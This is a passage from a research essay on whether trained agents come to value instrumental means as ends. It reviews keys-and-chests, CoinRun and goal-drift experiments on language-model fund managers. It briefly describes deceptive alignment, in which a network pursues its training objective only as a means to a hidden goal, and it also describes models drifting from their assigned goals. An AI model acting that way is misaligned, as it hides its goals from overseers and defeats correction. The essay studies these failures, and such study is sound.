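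*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) proposes some very general means that could become ends. It argues that among agents that survive, improve themselves and compete, selection favours goals that involve intelligence, keeping options open and expanding one's model of the world, all of which are useful for almost any purpose. But this claim is about which agents last, whereas a training task usually ends and the agent is scored on whether it finished. An agent that valued open options too highly would put off finishing and score lower.

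The conditions attached to a means matter for safety as well as performance. Wentworth and Lorell imagine a chef who cares only about a restaurant's long-term success and has to bake a cake for a customer. Other chefs are at work and nobody knows what the next customers will order, so the chef avoids using up ingredients and puts the eggs back where the others can find them. The chef also keeps clean plates and counter space available because almost every dish needs them, whereas a chef who cared only about the cake might seize them. Wentworth and Lorell suggest building AI systems that have only instrumental goals and no ultimate end. They hope such a system would avoid obstructing anyone else's plans and make its own behaviour easy to predict.

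In the comments on *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, a critic objected that the chefs cooperate because they share an end. The critic expected a system with no such end to convert the universe into batteries, computers and robots. The reply was that the system's constraints would forbid this wherever it interfered with other goals. Another commenter pointed out that a restaurant sometimes has to close for renovation, which stops every chef's work for a while. So a rule against interfering with other goals could also rule out good plans.

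If training turned means into ends, it would remove the constraints that Wentworth and Lorell rely on. The searches over simple rewards offered no alternative to treating means as ends, because a penalty for thirst applied whether or not there was any food. But when the reward could depend on the agent's history, as in Empty Rooms, the best reward found stopped encouraging exploration once the agent had reached the goal. A network that can represent when a means is useful may learn to value it only then.

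### When a learned value stops updating

A parcel robot that keeps learning will stop visiting the doorway if the mail room closes, but developers often stop training a system before they put it to use. Once its estimates are fixed, the robot still rates going forward from the doorway at 1 and waiting at 0.9, so it pushes against the closed door forever. A robot with a primary reward of 0.5 per step at the doorway also stays there forever, so nobody could tell from the robots' persistence which one valued the doorway for itself.

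If the mail room reopened, the robot with fixed estimates would deliver its parcel on the next step, while the other would stay where it was because it gets more reward by waiting than by delivering. To find out whether an agent treats a means as an end, one has to see what it gives up for the means while the real objective is still available.

Further training doesn't always remove a learned means either. In the simplest policy-gradient method, each change to the policy is proportional to the return. If the mail room closes and there is no other reward, every return is zero and the policy stops changing, so the robot keeps its habit of going to the doorway. Most practical versions subtract the return that the agent expected, so the first few failures weaken the habit. But the expected return also falls towards zero, and the weakening can stop before the habit has gone. A small penalty for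 each step would keep weakening it.

A fixed value becomes an end if the agent starts adding it up as if it were reward. Dabney and Barto deliberately caused this by using an optimal value function as an agent's reward, and the agent lingered near a square that was not the goal. The same could happen in a network that first learned which states were good and later developed a planner that treated those judgments as its goal.

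### Does greater capability remove the pressure?

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that separate rewards have less opportunity to help as the set of agents a designer can build grows. If the same is true inside a network, the pressure to value means as ends should weaken as the network gets better at planning and learning.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Thou Art Godshatter*, explains why such values might remain anyway. For millions of years, animals' brains could use only short-term desires, so evolution gave them rewards for things like eating fat, which tended to lead to offspring much later. When human ancestors began to reason about distant consequences, they used this ability to get what they already found rewarding. Using reasoning to pursue existing rewards was a fairly simple change, whereas making reproduction the only goal would have required rebuilding the brain's motivation system. People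 therefore enjoy sweets that harm them and have sex with contraception.

Yudkowsky also points out that nobody had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago. An ancestor who tried to maximise genetic fitness would have failed for lack of knowledge. This is another case of a limited agent doing better with a different goal. By itself, it suggests that such goals should disappear as knowledge grows. Only the difficulty of replacing existing rewards implies that those rewards will outlast the limits that made them useful. Yudkowsky allows that another billion years of selection might produce beings who care only about reproduction.

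The corridor shows how greater capability can remove part of a value and leave the rest. A doorway reward of 0.1 helps an agent that looks three steps ahead go straight to the goal. If the agent learns to look four steps ahead and keeps the same reward, it can plan to wait at the doorway and still reach the goal. So, like the six-step planner, it waits forever and never gets there.

Further selection would favour agents with a smaller doorway reward, but it might not find them. Any reward above 0.0098 leads to the same endless waiting, so cutting it from 0.1 to 0.09 makes no difference to the score unless the agent sometimes acts at random. Hubinger and colleagues make the general point that methods which improve a network by small changes can fail to reach a better design if the designs in between are no better. If the reward does fall below 0.0098, the agent reaches the goal as fast as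 possible in training, so reducing the reward to zero would not improve its score. If someone blocks the goal after training, an agent that still has this small reward will walk to the doorway and stay there.

A very capable network could keep much larger values than this. Hubinger and colleagues describe *deceptive alignment*, in which a network understands the base objective and pursues it only as a means to some other goal. Its score would depend little on that other goal, so training would do little to remove it. The ordering of bounded and unbounded agents cannot settle whether this will happen, because it is based only on the best scores that agents can reach, and two networks with different goals could both reach the best score.

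Language models also acquire their abilities in a different order from animals. Animals had rewards long before any of them could reason about distant consequences. A language model usually learns from a lot of text before it begins reinforcement learning, so it may already know that a locked box needs a key and gain less from valuing the key for itself. But the text also describes many people who want money, knowledge or influence for their own sake, and a model might pick up those values by imitation. It would then value recurring means as ends, but not because of its limits.

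## What do experiments on trained networks show?

Networks rewarded only for a final objective sometimes keep pursuing a means to it after the means has stopped helping. In the best-known case, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys later collected keys it had no use for. None of these experiments shows that a network valued a means for its own sake, because each result has a simpler explanation that the experimenters did not rule out.

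### What would count as evidence

Suppose a network gets reward for opening chests and never for picking up keys. If it keeps collecting keys when it already has enough, it may have come to value them for their own sake. For this to be good evidence, the reward must come from chests alone. The learned rewards that Marklund and colleagues describe already include reward for means such as keys, so an agent that hoards keys under them is only maximising its reward. Collecting keys must also have some downside for the agent while chests are still within reach. And the agent must be able to tell that it has enough keys, or its behaviour may be a simple mistake.

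*Predictive representations* (2024) reviews a similar test that psychologists use on animals. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less desirable, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill, and checks whether it keeps pressing when no food comes. After moderate training, rats tend to press less, which suggests they had been pressing to get the food. After extensive training, they often keep pressing, which suggests a habit. The test would not distinguish rats with a habit from rats that had come to like pressing the lever, since those would keep pressing too.

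An agent that keeps collecting keys could be doing so for at least four reasons:

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The agent values keys for themselves | It gives up chests to get keys, and looks for another route if something blocks the usual one |
| Its estimate of what a key is worth is out of date | It stops once it has enough experience of spare keys leading to nothing |
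| The sight of a key sets off a habit | It moves towards anything that looks like a key, but does not plan how to find more |
| Training never separated the two goals | It stops if enough of the training mazes contain spare keys |

The last explanation is compatible with any of the others because it concerns why training failed to correct the agent and doesn't specify what the agent learned.

### Keys and chests

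Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) ran the experiment in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, following a suggestion by Matthew Barnett. Their expanded 2022 version is titled *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent moves through a maze and picks up any key it touches. When it reaches a chest, it uses up one key to open it, and only opening chests brings reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. Training lasted 200 million steps on 100,000 different mazes, so memorising routes would not have been enough.

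In the test mazes, the agent took detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. These detours delayed its reward and so lowered its discounted return. Koch and colleagues describe this behaviour and show that the agent's return was much lower in the test mazes than in training, but they do not report how many surplus keys it collected.

They suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys because keys are more common than opened chests and were correlated with them in training. A beginner does find keys more often than it opens chests, since it needs a key first. But when keys are scarce, an agent that plays well uses each one to open a chest, so it collects about as many keys as it opens chests. The remaining advantage of a key is that it comes earlier. The thirst penalty in Hungry-Thirsty also gave an early signal of a later reward, but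 that signal was part of the reward. The maze agent got no reward for keys, so any early signal had to come from its own value estimates.

The agent also had no reason to leave a key behind in the training mazes, because "collect every key" and "collect the keys you need" led to the same behaviour. The screen shows the keys the agent is carrying, so the agent could in principle have seen that it had enough, but in training it never had to compare the number of keys it had with the number of chests left.

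Collected keys appear in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them. A habit of moving towards anything that looks like a key explains this better than a goal of owning keys, because the agent already had the keys it was chasing.

### Does the agent follow its own value estimates?

Koch and colleagues also trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When they moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The end of the level was only where the coin used to be, not a means of getting it, so this is not a case of a means becoming an end. But they used this agent to test whether behaviour follows learned value, which also matters for the keys.

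Their training method, PPO, trains two parts of a network together. The critic estimates the value of each situation, and the actor chooses the actions. In 950 images from the game, the critic gave the highest values to the end of the level, and the coin made no significant difference. The experimenters then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent guided by those estimates would have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and kept moving right in all of them.

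The critic affects the actor only during training, so an out-of-date estimate in the critic can't directly explain what the agent does after training. The actor has its own learned tendencies, which may also be out of date, and in CoinRun these differed from the critic's values. Koch and colleagues did not make the same comparison for keys and chests.

### How many spare keys does training need?

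Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the keys-and-chests world and added spare keys to some training mazes. Ordinary mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the others had 10 keys and 3 chests, so the agent could open at most three chests in either kind. They varied the share of mazes with spare keys from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tested the extremes, where none or all of the mazes had them.

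With ordinary training, agents kept pursuing the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of the mazes had spare keys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain this by how little the mistake lowers the average return. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and 1% of mazes have spare keys. An agent that plays perfectly in the other mazes and scores nothing in these loses at most 0.01 on average. If training only gets within 0.01 of the best possible average return, it may well produce this agent. They prove that such a failure is possible whenever the share of mazes that separate the two goals is no larger than the gap between the average return that training reaches and the best possible one, but they do not prove how likely it is.

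The experimenters also tried methods that train more on mazes with high *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's return. In theory, keeping the worst regret low guarantees good performance in any mix of mazes. In keys and chests, however, one of these methods did worse than ordinary training. It used the highest return the agent had achieved in a maze as its estimate of the best possible return there. With only three chests to find, an agent rarely gets a high return by chance, so the method underestimated regret. When the experimenters supplied the true maximum, the method worked at every share above zero that they tried.

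These results support the explanation that training had not separated the two goals. They do not show whether the agents had learned a habit or a terminal value, because training on enough mazes where the goals conflict could remove either.

The experiments also don't suggest that means are especially likely to become goals. In another of the study's worlds, a mouse had to find cheese that usually lay in one corner of a maze. Agents learned to go to that corner, even though going there isn't a means to anything, and again about 10% of the mazes had to break the pattern to prevent this. In a third world, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, agents learned to go to the dish, and 1% was enough to prevent it.

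The goal an agent learns can also depend on chance. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem, and it consistently chose the star. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* followed this up with more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. The agents had learned to detect the gem through one colour channel of the image. The channel was arbitrary, and repeating the training with a different random seed could change the agent's preference.

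### Shields and a misleading guide

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents collect apples while avoiding monsters. They can pick up shields, and when a monster runs into a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield disappear. Shields are useful only for protection, so they stop being useful once the monsters are gone. The experimenters trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps. In long episodes, the agent trained on 25 steps collected more shields and fewer apples than the one trained on 200. The agent trained on 100 steps behaved almost the same as the one trained on 200.

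Agents with 100-step episodes lived long enough to encounter situations without monsters, and the paper attributes their success to that variety. The 25-step agent had learned in a world where shields were nearly always worth having. This difference in experience explains the result more directly than the idea that a limited agent was treating a means as an end. Fish-or-Bait might suggest that idea, because the best reward there also changed with the agent's lifetime. The experiment with shields does not separate the effect of a short life from the effect of never seeing shields fail to help.

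DeepMind (2022) describes an agent that had a better chance to notice the change. It had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, which it learned to find by following an expert. After training, the experimenters replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the replacement and kept receiving penalties, even though it could observe them.

So the agent had the information that following had stopped working. That still doesn't show that it valued following for its own sake, because an agent can receive a number as an input without having learned how to respond to it. An agent whose guides have always been reliable has had no occasion to learn that a penalty means it should stop following.

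### Goals that outlast their reward

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether an agent keeps a preference after it is no longer rewarded. Their agents moved through small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained copies on a second goal, for 108 agents in all. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, using 276 different pairs of objects.

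The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even between objects they had never seen. When the researchers scored each object using some of an agent's choices, the scores predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Agents also kept their preferences from the first stage through the second, even for colours and shapes that no longer brought reward. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it developed a weaker preference for the new feature.

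Brown and Young explain all this with a simple model, in which training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level and divides the increase among the object's features. Suppose the level is 2, every preference starts at 0, and colour and shape are equally easy to notice. The agent trains first on a red cross, which raises "red" and "cross" to 1 each. It then trains on a black cross, which already has a value of 1 because of its shape. Training adds only 1 more, so "black" and "cross" gain 0.5 each.

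| Preference for | After the red cross | After the black cross as well | After the black cross alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Black | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

"Red" stays at 1 because the second stage contains no red objects, so the agent never loses reward by going to one. The surviving preference therefore looks like a learned value that the agent has had no chance to correct. The full model, with 57 parameters for 298 agents, fitted the data better than a version that used only the last stage of training. A version that left out the order of the stages fitted almost as well as the full model, so the order explains little of the variation.

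These experiments used one training run per agent and one type of network. Every first goal had itself brought reward, and no object helped the agent reach another. The experiments therefore show that a network can keep a preference that no longer serves a purpose, but not that it would develop a preference for something useful only for reaching something else.

*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) gives another example of behaviour that outlasts its cause. The researchers changed a setting in each agent to produce behaviour resembling a disorder such as anxiety. They later restored the setting in some agents, left it altered in others, and gave both groups the same amount of extra training. In some cases the behaviour persisted in the restored agents, because their cautious or short-sighted policies still earned enough reward that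 they never went back to the states where they could have learned better.

### A language model and a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a task much like keys and chests. The model received a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs.

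The experimenters then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them. About 97% of its moves were optimal, and three-quarters of the rest went towards the key. Random moves would often go towards the key too, because two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to any given square. The model spent at most about 2% of its moves on detours towards the key.

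A third version had two equally short paths, one of which contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in an identical grid without the key. The key also changed the model's routes considerably. But Arghal and colleagues don't report how often the model took the same path when the key was absent, so part of the 67% may reflect a preference for that path.

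The experimenters conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games and doesn't always suppress this association when the task makes it irrelevant. This would be a habit triggered by a familiar object. The same detours could also come from a weak terminal value for keys or from imitating people who pick up keys in games. Because the experimenters did not train the model themselves, the results do not show whether its interest in keys came from text or from reinforcement learning.

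### Temporary goals in long tasks

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested for what they call early signs of *intrinsification*, in which an AI system adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent one. Language models managed a simulated investment fund. The experimenters told them to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, but first to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size. They varied the length of the profit phase up to 64 steps, then watched for ten more steps to see whether the model returned to the emissions goal.

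To measure the drift, they compared each run with one in which the model pursued low emissions from the start. If a model put 80% of its budget into low-emission companies in the comparison run and 60% after the profit phase, its drift score was 0.2. A second score measured whether the model had failed to sell its old high-emission shares. They repeated each test 20 times.

All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, though by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to buying low-emission shares in all 240 runs, and at worst was slightly slow to sell the shares it had bought earlier. The models generally drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong shares.

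Some of this drift could have happened because the models didn't notice that the profit phase was over, since they had to use a tool to check the size of the fund. But when the experimenters asked the models at the end to state their goal, those that had drifted more were also more likely to state the wrong one. In these runs, the fund's staff and investors had also sent messages pressing the models to pursue profit.

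Three further tests looked for the cause:

- The experimenters replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Drift was mostly much lower, so the distance from the original instructions does not explain it.
- They replaced the model's own earlier responses with random text. Drift grew with the number of these responses, as one would expect if models copy the pattern of what they have already done.
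- They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the profit phase of a GPT-4o mini run to continue. It then bought some of the wrong shares, which it had never done after its own profit phase.

Arike and colleagues call the evidence for copying only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) adds evidence from more recent models in a similar simulation. These models were good at keeping to their goal under pressure, but they often drifted when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted.

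A habit triggered by the context fits these results better than a new terminal value does. The profit goal came from the instructions, and the models' weights did not change during the task. The experiments therefore show how a model can start pursuing a means instead of its goal within one long task, but not whether training makes a network value that means for its own sake.

### Limits and recurring means

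If bounded networks tend to value means that recur in training, the tendency should depend on the networks' limits and on how often a means recurs. None of these studies varied either factor, with the rest of training held fixed, and measured how much the network pursued a means.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied how often some of the keys in their mazes were surplus. This came close to varying recurrence, but their agents needed keys in every maze. Their results fit the claim that selection favours an unconditional preference for means that rarely fail, but the same training failure occurred with corners and dishes. They also found that much longer training made agents slightly more likely to pursue the cheese instead of the dish, so a limit on training time mattered a little there, though the dish was not a means.

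Koch and colleagues suggest that, where the true reward is hard to predict, a larger network may be less likely to settle on a substitute goal. This agrees with the account based on limits, but they did not test networks of different sizes. In Arike and colleagues' simulation, the most capable model drifted least after pursuing a temporary goal. But those models differ in many ways besides their limits, and a weaker model may be worse at following a two-part instruction.

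*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) does control how many times an action is rewarded before the reward stops. Its simulated agent presses a lever for reward in 100 to 2,000 trials, and the experimenters measure how much it still presses after 750 trials without reward. But pressing the lever produces the reward directly, so the agent never has to use one thing to get another. The design therefore tests the strength of a habit, not whether a means has become an end.
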